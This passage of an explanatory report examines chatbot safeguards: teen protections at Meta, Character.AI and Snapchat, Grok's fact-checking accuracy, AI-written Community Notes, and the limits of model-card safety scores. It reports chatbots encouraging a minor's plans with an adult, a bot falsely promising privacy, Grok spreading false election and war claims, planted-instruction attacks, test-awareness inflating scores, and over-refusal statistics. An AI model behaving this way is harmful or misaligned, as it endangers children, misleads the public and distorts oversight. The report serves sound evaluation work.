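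Meta planned to let parents turn off one-on-one chats with characters or block particular characters. Fortune (2025) noted that parents would not be able to turn off the Meta AI assistant or read full chats.

On 23 January 2026, Meta announced that it would stop teenagers everywhere from using its AI characters until it had built a new version. The ban covers anyone whose stated birthday makes them a teenager, and users whom Meta's age-prediction software identifies as likely teenagers. Meta called this a temporary pause, and gave no date for the characters' return in its April and July announcements about teenagers and AI.

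The assistant, Meta AI, remained available. Since April, parents who supervise a teenager's account have been able to see which topics the teenager discussed with it in the past week, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* explains that parents see up to ten topics at a time but none of the messages, and that the teenager sees the same list. A parent who sees "mental health" therefore can't tell from the list whether the teenager was nervous about exams or had a much more serious problem.

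In July, Meta began warning supervising parents if a chat suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. It also let parents choose a stricter setting in which Meta AI declines more requests. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the supervision tools reached the separate Meta AI app only in October, so for about six months a teenager could avoid the topic list by switching apps.

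These rules are far stricter than the ones that leaked. But Meta has not published the revised standards, and its announcements include no figures on how often the assistant still breaks them.

### Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued that October, alleging that the service had abused him emotionally and sexually and caused his death. Two Texas families sued in December. One alleged that after a 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. In September 2025 the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado sued over her suicide.

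*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI settled several of these cases in 2026. As a result, no trial tested whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

In December 2024, Character.AI moved under-18s to a separate model with tighter limits on romantic content and added filters on both their messages and the characters' replies. These measures are close to standard advice, but they don't seem to have been enough. Adult researchers working with two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, later spent 50 hours talking to 50 characters through accounts registered to children. In September 2025 they reported 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation.

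The testers were trying to elicit harmful responses and decided for themselves what counted as harmful, so their rate is weak evidence of how often an ordinary teenager would encounter harm. ParentsTogether Action was also hardly neutral, since it had warned about Meta's chatbot months before the Reuters report, according to Common Dreams. But a system with a special model and filters for children should not have failed hundreds of times in 50 hours, even with testers trying to make it fail.

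That October, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, then removed the feature by 25 November and offered them tools for making stories and videos instead. This is the strictest measure any of these companies has taken. It makes the operator's technical task much simpler, because the operator only has to work out who is under 18 rather than recognise grooming or emotional dependence in millions of conversations. The ban also hurts teenagers who used the characters harmlessly or found them comforting, and some of them will have moved to less careful services.

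Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It then put its platform and users' conversations up for auction. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general tried to stop the sale. They said the company had promised never to sell users' data, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). In a consumer groups' test described in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026), a chatbot posing as a therapist also promised to keep everything the user shared private.

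Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says that chats will move with the platform so that users can keep their accounts, and that no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to the buyer. A court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December.

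Excluding the minors' accounts is a real concession, but it only covers users whom Character.AI knows to be minors. If a 15-year-old claimed to be 20 and the age check missed it, the buyer gets the chats. The buyer also gets the AI models, and Jones argues that the court should first establish whether Character.AI built them from data it had no right to collect. If it trained them on children's conversations, withholding the chat logs will not undo that.

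### Snapchat's My AI

In March 2023, shortly before Snap's chatbot, My AI, reached all Snapchat users, a Washington Post columnist posed as a 15-year-old and got advice from it on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis at a party. In another test, a tester posing as a 13-year-old girl revealed over several messages that she was planning a romantic trip with a 31-year-old man, and the bot encouraged her.

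Snap then gave My AI access to users' registered ages so that it could adapt its answers. Snapchat already had users' birthdays, so this was an easy improvement that Snap could have made before launch. Snap also said that only 0.01% of the replies it had reviewed broke its rules, a figure with the same weakness as Meta's 0.02%.

The UK's data protection regulator issued a preliminary notice in October 2023 over Snap's assessment of the privacy risks to children. It closed the case the following May, after Snap carried out a fuller one. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission referred a complaint about My AI's risks to young users to the Justice Department, without publishing its evidence. Utah made its own allegations about My AI in a lawsuit that June.

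### How many young people use chatbots this way, and does it hurt them?

A 2025 Common Sense Media survey, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites in a letter to Meta, found that 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and roughly half used one regularly. Gallup got a lower figure when it surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% of them had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Trying a companion once is a much looser measure than using AI as one, and the surveys also covered different ages and countries.

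Another survey, by the Christian youth organisation Young Life, covered 11 countries. It also found that more than a third of young people had an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Most of those who had one said it was easier to open up to than certain friends or family members. A teenager in danger may therefore tell a chatbot before telling anyone else.

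Gallup found more loneliness among people who used AI as a friend. Its researchers warn that they can't tell whether lonely people turn to chatbots, whether chatbots affect people's social lives, or whether something else explains the link. They also found that young people with no close friendships of any kind were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family, and lacking one could plausibly lead to both loneliness and heavy chatbot use.

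Researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 adults for four weeks in a study published in 2025. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but let them choose how much to use the chatbot. Those who used it most were lonelier and socialised less by the end. As with Gallup's result, this does not show whether heavy use was the cause. The study also included no children.

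Transcripts from tests with child accounts show that chatbots have encouraged dangerous plans. Nobody has shown that companion chatbots make the average teenager lonelier, but a small average effect is compatible with severe harm to a few users. The transcripts are therefore better evidence of whether the chatbots are safe.

### Can a platform tell who is a child?

Almost every protection for minors depends on an age check. Asking for a birthday stops only children who answer honestly. Meta and Character.AI both use software that predicts age from how someone uses an account, to find minors who claim to be adults. Neither company has published error rates that would let outsiders judge how well it works.

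As with filters, the balance between the two kinds of error matters, which here are missed minors and wrongly flagged adults. Character.AI reportedly has 2.1 million minors among 21 million accounts. If a service with that mix used software that found 90% of the minors and wrongly flagged 5% of the adults, it would miss 210,000 children and treat 945,000 adults as teenagers. A third of the people it flagged would be adults. A wrong flag is a nuisance if it only leads to milder answers, but if it shuts people out of the product, many of them will have to prove their age.

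Users usually prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. In tests by the US standards agency NIST in 2024, even the best software for judging age from a face was wrong by about three years on average. It can tell a 12-year-old from a 30-year-old, but often not a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Documents are more accurate but more dangerous to store. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal decisions about their age.

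Platforms should use age prediction to choose the default settings and ask for documents only when an adult objects. They should also make their basic rules safe for children they fail to identify. For example, an assistant that responds well to anyone who mentions suicide does less harm when the age check is wrong.

### Watching the whole conversation and calling for help

Meta's July system is the most developed attempt to act on what a teenager tells a chatbot. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), a dedicated AI system flags chats that suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm, including subtle references, and a person reviews each one before Meta alerts a parent. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta still sends the alert and accepts that some alerts will be false alarms.

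Human review should remove the most obvious mistakes, but it takes time that a teenager in crisis may not have. Meta doesn't report how many alerts it sends, how many are mistaken or how many cases it misses. The alerts reach only parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. Meta says the number of supervised teenagers in the US more than doubled in a year, but the starting point seems to have been low. The Washington Post reported that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had supervision switched on at the end of 2022.

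Meta was also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult or teenager seemed to be at imminent risk. It already does this for posts, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025. That shows it can run such a system on a large scale, but it gives no figures for how many of those people were in danger or how the resulting visits turned out. A needless police visit can be frightening, and in some places dangerous.

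The chatbot's replies in the meantime also matter. Meta asked more than 75 clinicians to review its assistant's answers to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm. It is using their comments to make the assistant acknowledge teenagers' feelings and avoid ending conversations too abruptly.

The privacy objection is strongest against this kind of monitoring, because software has to read everything and strangers read some of it. A teenager who is being abused at home, or who is gay and has hostile parents, could be worse off after an alert. Others may stop confiding in the chatbot once they know about the alerts, or switch to one that doesn't send any. Larry Magid, who runs the online-safety group ConnectSafely, supports Meta's alerts but accepts that teenagers have a right to privacy. That seems the right balance for suicide, but the case for reporting ordinary worries is much weaker.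 Meta could reduce the risk further by letting the reviewer send a counsellor's details only to the teenager when the chat suggests that a parent is the problem.

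## Do chatbots in reply threads spread false claims or correct them?

A filter can usually detect nude images or talk of suicide from the content alone, but it can't detect a false claim that way. The sentence "the ballot deadline has passed in Ohio" can be false in July and true in September, so software would need the date and the state's election calendar to check it. Pictures and videos are just as difficult, because a genuine video of a burning building becomes misinformation when somebody labels it with the wrong city.

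In breaking news, the evidence needed to check a claim may not exist yet. An hour after an explosion, the only accounts of it may be the posts that people want checked, and a chatbot that searches X and the web will find those same posts. Chatbots struggle even when the evidence has been available for years. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by the US fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models had to predict which of six ratings each claim had received. They did better when researchers supplied selected evidence, which nobody can do for a rumour that started an hour ago.

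### How often is Grok right?

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and to a similar bot from the AI search company Perplexity between February and September 2025. They also compared the bots' verdicts on a small sample of posts with those of professional fact-checkers. In later papers, Bobek and colleagues give 54.5% as the agreement between Grok and the fact-checkers, while Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, give 57.9%. Both quote the study correctly, but they use different versions of it.

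| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests counted | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts that fact-checkers rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with fact-checkers | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

The September figure is more reliable because it comes from more posts. With only 100 posts, chance alone could move the result by about ten points either way. Grok's own score changed much less than the gap between Grok and professional fact-checkers. In February, Grok agreed with fact-checkers 9.5 points less often than they agreed with each other, a significant difference. By September, the gap was 1.4 points.

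Part of that change may come from the researchers measuring different things. Wack and Warren attribute the 57.9% to "Grok-3", which could mean the model rather than the @grok account. In the February version, Grok models had done better through xAI's developer service than the account did on X.

Neither figure means that Grok is wrong more than 40% of the time, because professionals also disagreed on about 40% of the posts. Many posts mix facts with exaggeration, so two careful people can rate them differently. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they both checked. They gave opposite ratings, one true and one false, in only 13.6% of cases.

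The answers seem to influence people. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to answers they knew came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity's answers.

### People also doubt true posts

Wack and Warren sampled 10% of the January and February 2026 replies that asked Grok whether a post was true. They excluded questioned posts that had been deleted or were themselves replies, which left 29,294. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of these and rated 51.4% of those true.

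A chatbot can be as useful when it confirms a true story as when it corrects a false one, and other fact-checkers rarely confirm true stories. In a large collection of professional fact-checks, only 8% of the verdicts were "true". Community Notes can't publicly confirm a post, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Contributors still wrote 2,981 notes supporting the questioned posts, and X displayed none of them.

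The 51.4% figure is based on Grok's own judgements, so it doesn't show that Grok was right. To check them, Wack and Warren gave a sample of the posts to a Perplexity model. Where that model could reach a verdict, its verdict matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" answers and 79.8% of Grok's "false" ones. This is some evidence that Grok's answers were accurate, but two chatbots that search the same web pages can make the same mistakes.

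### Fast answers, small audiences

Grok's main advantage over Community Notes is speed. In the spring of 2025, Bobek and colleagues found that Grok typically answered in under three minutes, and by early 2026 Wack and Warren measured a median of 59 seconds. In the 2025 data, the first note that raters found helpful appeared a median of 21 hours after the post. Most questioned posts never get a note. Only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample displayed one, and Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a note.

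These answers reached few people, though, like the replies that Mei and colleagues tracked. The median answer in the 2025 data got 44 views, whereas everyone who sees a post also sees its note. Grok mostly informs the person who asked, which limits the damage from a wrong answer but also means a correct one does little to stop a false post from spreading.

Community Notes is unlikely to correct Grok when it is wrong, because Grok's answers are replies and notes rarely appear on replies. Of the 5,384 questioned replies that Wack and Warren set aside, only one displayed a note.

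Using Grok may also make it less unpleasant to correct people. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) examined 100 replies disputing false claims about subjects such as vaccines, elections and mass shootings. Users wrote 50 of the corrections in their own words, and in the other 50 they quoted Grok or asked it to judge the claim. Within 24 hours, 36 of the corrections in users' own words (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack, while none of those using Grok had.

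The difference is too large to be due to chance, although zero attacks in 50 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. It is much less certain that Grok caused the difference. Someone who asks "is this true?" hasn't yet contradicted anybody, so the question may draw less anger than a blunt correction even if no chatbot is involved. The study also included only corrections that had received a reply. If Grok's own answer counted as that reply, some of the Grok corrections may have had no human response. Caramancion accepts that an observational study of this size can't establish cause. The study also didn't measure whether Grok's corrections were accurate or changed anyone's mind.

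### Elections, wars and fake pictures

Within hours of Joe Biden's withdrawal from the US presidential race on 21 July 2024, Grok gave users the false answer that the ballot deadline had passed in several states. Grok was then available only to paying subscribers, with a disclaimer advising them to verify its answers. NBC Philadelphia describes a letter from five states' top election officials, according to which people shared the claim in posts that reached millions and Grok kept repeating it until 31 July. The officials complained that X had delayed the correction after learning of the error, according to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Secretary Simon Joins Four Secretaries of State in Letter to X Corporation* (2024).

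States publish their deadlines, so Grok's answers about them were unusually easy to check. But during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, much of the evidence was missing or fake. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and contradictory verdicts from Grok. Arab News' *Grok shows ‘flaws’ in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* reports that Grok had trouble with fake visuals and even with facts that others had already confirmed.

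During the same war, a false story spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked 11 chatbots about it six days after the first claim appeared, and six repeated it as fact. On X, the Grok and Perplexity accounts also told users that it was true, and Perplexity's post cited "multiple credible reports".

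When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, manipulated content spread much further than in earlier conflicts, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). The same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims it was checking, once just before it published each article and again afterwards to see whether the answers had improved.

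In five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major chatbot errors, 33 of them before publication. Of those 33, 27 concerned pictures or videos, and 23 involved Grok. Grok described an AI-generated picture of burning Jewish charity ambulances as real and misidentified a video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as showing Tel Aviv. Most of the chatbots identified a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as genuine.

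Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so these numbers can't be used to calculate an error rate. It used developer services, which may behave differently from the consumer apps and the @grok account. OpenAI objected that the testers had supplied links to social media posts instead of the picture files. Google said some of the Gemini models were out of date, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. But Google retested them after Full Fact had contacted it, and by then Gemini could have found the published fact-checks.

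Those articles clearly helped in some cases. Every chatbot that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself after Full Fact published its article. Grok also withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he wasn't the mayor. Chatbots therefore depend partly on human fact-checkers and are least reliable in the hours before those fact-checkers finish.

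Better evidence would not prevent errors that come from the operator's own instructions, such as the "white genocide" replies of May 2025.

### Redirecting, declining and labelling uncertainty

A filter can't check whether a ballot deadline is correct, but it can easily detect questions about voting, so a chatbot can redirect users who ask them to a voting information site. The five election officials asked X to send such questions to CanIVote.org, a non-partisan site, as ChatGPT already did. Later that August, Fortune (2024) reported that, after the complaint, X had changed Grok to direct users to Vote.gov, a government site, before answering questions about elections.

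Putting a link to an official page before Grok's answer is an easy and sensible fix for questions that have an official answer, such as where to vote or whether a medicine has been recalled. It doesn't correct what Grok writes after the link, and it doesn't help with a video of an explosion, because there is no official page to link to.

Declining to judge a post is better suited to breaking news, but Grok hardly ever does it. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% of the posts it answered about and declined to judge only 2.1%. That is probably too few, given how often chatbots misidentify recent pictures. A chatbot could reasonably decline whenever a post is less than a few hours old and all the evidence for it comes from other posts, though the rumour would then go unanswered while it is spreading fastest.

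Readers may misunderstand a label that marks a claim as uncertain. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of AI fact-checks on political headlines. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not make participants significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by people did. Participants became more likely to believe false headlines that the model labelled as uncertain, and less likely to believe true headlines that it wrongly labelled as false.

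These results conflict with the more encouraging experiment by Renault and colleagues. The earlier experiment used a 2023 model and short headlines, so the newer result is probably a better guide to current chatbots. The warning about "unsure" still matters, because readers can easily take the word to mean "possibly true". A chatbot would be more useful if it said what isn't yet known, such as where or when a video was filmed.

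### Do citations help?

When a chatbot cites a source, readers can check the answer, and the operator's software can check that the link works and that the page supports the claim. Wack and Warren found that Grok named a source or gave a link in only 30.4% of its answers. In another 59.8% it mentioned only unnamed reports or searches, and in the rest it offered no evidence.

A citation can also be wrong. eWeek's *Musk's Grok 3 '94% Inaccurate'* (March 2025) reported on a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. More than 60% of the answers had incorrect or misleading citations. Perplexity's error rate was 37%, and Grok 3's was the highest at 94%. Current models are much newer, but one of the Gemini models in Full Fact's trial still supported a false statement about King Charles with links to fake news articles.

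Chatbots and people can also cite each other. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) found that 2.6% of human-written Community Notes linked to Grok. If a chatbot later treats those notes as independent evidence, a mistake by Grok can appear to have human support.

### AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes go through a much stricter check than Grok's replies. A note appears under a post only when contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers and its own team submit AI-written notes, and the same contributors decide whether those notes appear. This rating step works rather like an output filter run by people, because it keeps a note from the general public until enough contributors approve it.

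Li and Bakker tested such a system on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and an OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, decided whether a note was needed and wrote it. The system wrote no note for 29.0% of the posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and for another 6.9% because there was too little evidence. The researchers used 108,169 ratings to compare the system's 1,614 published notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

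Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, and left-leaning raters favoured them by nearly as much. Among right-leaning raters the advantage was only about 0.01. The paper describes this as success across the political spectrum, which somewhat overstates the result among right-leaning raters, although they also scored the AI notes higher.

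X nevertheless displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13.1%) than of the human notes (18.0%). Timing seems to explain at least part of this gap, because the AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, and late notes collect fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores. A slightly higher share of them would also have qualified for display, but that difference could be due to chance.

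The AI notes' high ratings don't prove the notes were accurate. Raters praised them for better sources and more neutral language, but when raters criticised a note, they called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones. They were also more likely to call an AI note unnecessary than a human one, often because the system had corrected a joke. The AI had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, a weakness Full Fact also found.

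By June 2026, a single AI system was writing 52% of the notes that raters found helpful enough to appear on X. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe this system, the Community Writer, which their team at SpaceXAI runs. Replies such as "@grok is this true?" help determine which posts it examines. It drafts several notes with two versions of Grok, and separate checks discard drafts that are unnecessary or poorly sourced. After submission, it deletes notes that attract bad ratings.

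The Community Writer and the @grok account both use Grok models, but only the Community Writer's work needs raters' approval before a wide audience sees it. X could apply some of the same automatic checks to @grok's replies, at least for posts that are spreading quickly. The sourcing check would be the most useful.

A displayed note reduces the spread of a false post. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. But according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), notes have historically appeared only after about 80% of a post's engagement. The paper also cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never display any. AI writers have added to the supply of notes. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of helpful notes rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived, and that 42% of the posts with a helpful note had only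 AI-written ones.

More notes also need more people to rate them. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' suggestions. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May. The suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when they challenged the draft's main claim. But X displayed these notes less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, largely because too few contributors took part.

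Grok's popularity may be making that shortage worse. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou on Community Notes activity in the three months after the @grok account launched. Requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the levels projected from the previous three months. Three months is a short baseline, and participation could have been declining for other reasons. But if people are asking Grok instead of contributing to Community Notes, X will have fewer raters to catch its AI writers' mistakes.

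## How can anyone tell whether the safeguards work?

Researchers could measure how often Grok agreed with fact-checkers because Grok posts its verdicts in public. Most safeguards are harder to measure because the public can't see when they succeed. If a filter blocks a fake nude, for example, only the platform and the person who requested the image know.

Companies make claims about their safeguards. SpaceXAI, for example, promised "our best-calibrated safeguards to date" in *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). Anyone who wants to check such a claim can test the model, test the combined system, or measure what reaches the public.

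| Evidence | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model test | How the model answers a set of requests | Filters, the platform's system prompt, threads, image tools |
| System test | How the product answers requests that testers chose | Requests nobody thought of trying |
| Field measurement | What the product gave real users | Private chats, deleted posts, blocked attempts |

Model tests are cheap and repeatable, so a developer can ask every new version the same questions and see whether its trained limits have weakened. But they are a poor guide to how the product behaves, because they leave out everything the platform adds to the model.

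Reuters reporters ran a system test in January 2026 when they asked Grok for sexualised edits of their own photographs. It showed that the product failed, but not whether the model or a filter was at fault.

Field measurement doesn't require testers to think of the right prompts, but its results depend on what users ask for. If the number of sexualised images on X halves in a month, the safeguards may have improved or people may have lost interest. To tell which, you need to know how many people asked for them. Researchers can count the public requests to @grok, but only the company can count requests in the Grok app.

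### What Grok 4.20's score of 0.00 covers

In April 2026, xAI reported that Grok 4.20 had a violation rate of 0.00 on several thousand requests that broke its safety policy. The requests were in six languages, and a separate model judged whether Grok had helped or refused. When xAI added jailbreaks to the user's message, the rate rose only to 0.01, or to 0.02 in a mode where several agents work together.

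That is a real improvement if, as seems likely, the test was the same one on which Grok 4.1 answered 5% or 7% of requests. But xAI has used this set of questions since Grok 4, and a developer who keeps testing with the same questions can end up with a model that does better on them than on others. The questions are also private, so nobody outside the company can check how hard they are.

The requests and jailbreaks were all single messages with no conversation before them, so the score doesn't measure how the safeguards work in long chats. It also doesn't cover images, because the card reports no test of Grok Imagine, the image generator, and it doesn't cover the @grok account's public replies. The card's closest test to a hostile thread is AgentDojo, where planted instructions succeeded a third of the time.

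xAI's automated audit used more elaborate scenarios and found much more misuse, especially under system prompts that encouraged it. The audit also raised a different problem. In about 9% of cases, Grok 4.20 wrote that it might be in a test, and xAI accepts that it could also notice without writing so. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores will be too good. The card doesn't report whether Grok does this.

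xAI let outside evaluators test the refusal policy as well. They used an early version of the model and concentrated on catastrophic risks, which are not the usual problem on a social network, and the card doesn't give their results.

### What a perfect score can prove

Suppose a chatbot gets through 3,000 tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

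(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

Safeguards with a perfect score could therefore still fail on one in every 1,000 harmful requests. If people send a million such requests, up to 1,000 could get a harmful answer. To lower that limit to one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

The real limit can easily be higher. If the 3,000 tests were 500 requests in six languages, and the model treated every translation alike, they would count as only 500 independent tests, and the limit would be 0.6%. xAI also rounds its rates to two decimal places, so 14 failures in 3,000 would appear as 0.00. With 14 failures, the limit would be about 0.73%.

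All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use. Testing a chatbot with thousands of written requests for help with crime doesn't show how it will respond when asked to edit a photograph of a classmate. Real users also try again after a refusal. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, someone who tries 20 different wordings has about a 2% chance of getting through at least once. They can then share any wording that worked.

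### Does the Grok 4.6 card test what people use on X?

SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 reports a wider range of safety tests. Grok 4.6 complied with 0.93% of a general set of harmful requests, down from 1.10% for Grok 4.5, and with none of the requests in the child-safety test.

These tests are better than the older ones in some ways. The child-safety and self-harm tests include conversations of several messages, and the general set includes requests whose harmful purpose is well hidden. The newer questions are probably harder, so Grok 4.6's result of 0.93% is not evidence that it is less safe than Grok 4.20, which had a result of 0.00.

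The card still includes no tests of Grok as deployed on X, where the model was not yet available when SpaceXAI published the card. SpaceXAI says the safety results also apply to Grok Build, its coding tool, but makes no such claim for the @grok account. The card also includes no tests in reply threads or of image generation.

It's hard to tell whether SpaceXAI's refusal figures come from tests of the model alone or of the whole system. The company credits refusals to training, system prompts and, on some services, filters, but doesn't state which were running in each test. The cybersecurity test is clearer, because SpaceXAI says it ran that test with the release's standard safeguards.

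The general figure also averages results across all the major policy categories, so readers can't see how Grok does on hate speech or harassment. Because the card omits the number of requests in the safety tests, readers can't calculate the margin of error either. Five days after publication, SpaceXAI corrected several results, including the one for self-harm. It was right to list the corrections, but it left out the old figures, so readers can't tell how large the mistakes were.

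### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

A benchmark is a standard set of questions for comparing models. Developers need two kinds to measure both types of error. One uses harmful requests to measure harmful compliance, the share that get a harmful answer. The other uses harmless requests, often ones that sound dangerous, to measure over-refusal, the share that the model refuses.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured refusal and compliance in 21 openly available models, although its results table lists 22. The study collected more than 7.1 million answers using four English-language benchmarks. AI judges labelled each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. An answer that politely corrected a hateful premise counted as safe, so a model could score well without refusing.

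The table gives results for five models on OR-Bench, a benchmark made largely of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

DeepSeek-R1-7B has the best result in the middle column, but it gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the harmful requests. Airavata refused far more than any other model and was still unsafe. Qwen2.5-7B did well on both measures, which shows that a model can be safe without a lot of over-refusal.

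Across all the models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, or practically zero. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about its harmful compliance. This conclusion is a little too strong, because with 21 models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. The result also applies only to comparisons between different models. An operator who lowers the threshold on a single filter will still block more harmless content, as in the earlier example with three thresholds.

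A model's score can depend heavily on the benchmark. Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench but 1.6% of those in XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe questions with similar wording. DeepSeek-R1-7B's rate of harmful compliance was 29.7% on OR-Bench and 0.2% on ToxiGen, a collection of hateful statements about different groups. A company could make either model look good by choosing the benchmark after seeing the results.

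Averages also hide how a model treats different groups. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jews. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Airavata's harmful compliance rate was 4.2% overall but 9.0% for prompts about people with mental disabilities. A platform that published one figure for hate speech could miss both problems.

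None of the models tested was Grok, and most are old and small, so their individual scores don't help someone much in choosing a chatbot today. The case for reporting both rates doesn't depend on those scores. Readers also need both rates to judge SpaceXAI's claim about Grok 4.7's calibration, and the company's model cards for the two previous models gave over-refusal figures only for cybersecurity.

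### Can an AI model grade the answers?

No research team could read 7.1 million answers, so Al Hasan and Biswas used two models as judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B. The judges agreed almost perfectly about over-refusal, with a correlation of 0.990, but much less about harmful compliance, where the correlation was 0.356.

Disagreement between the judges can change a score a great deal. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance was 0.11% according to the Llama judge and 1.12% according to the Qwen judge, about ten times as high. Refusals are usually easy to recognise. The judges differed mostly over answers that gave a warning and then helped, or helped only indirectly, and people would disagree about some of those too.

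One of the researchers then checked 50 XSTest cases on which the judges had disagreed, and reported agreeing with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. Those numbers can't both be right as described, because a person could agree with at most one judge in each case, so the two counts could total no more than 50. The check therefore doesn't help decide which judge to trust. Both judges were also among the models tested, which creates a risk of favouritism, although using judges from two different companies reduces it.

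xAI and SpaceXAI also use a model to grade refusals, and their cards don't name it or report how often people agree with it. Grok 4.6's 0.93% might be several times higher or lower with another grader. The fall from Grok 4.5's 1.10% is more trustworthy if the same grader judged both, since its mistakes would probably affect the two scores in much the same way. A developer could improve on this cheaply by having people grade a few hundred answers, including a random selection of those the model had called safe, and publishing how often they disagreed with it.

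### Test accounts and Ofcom's audit

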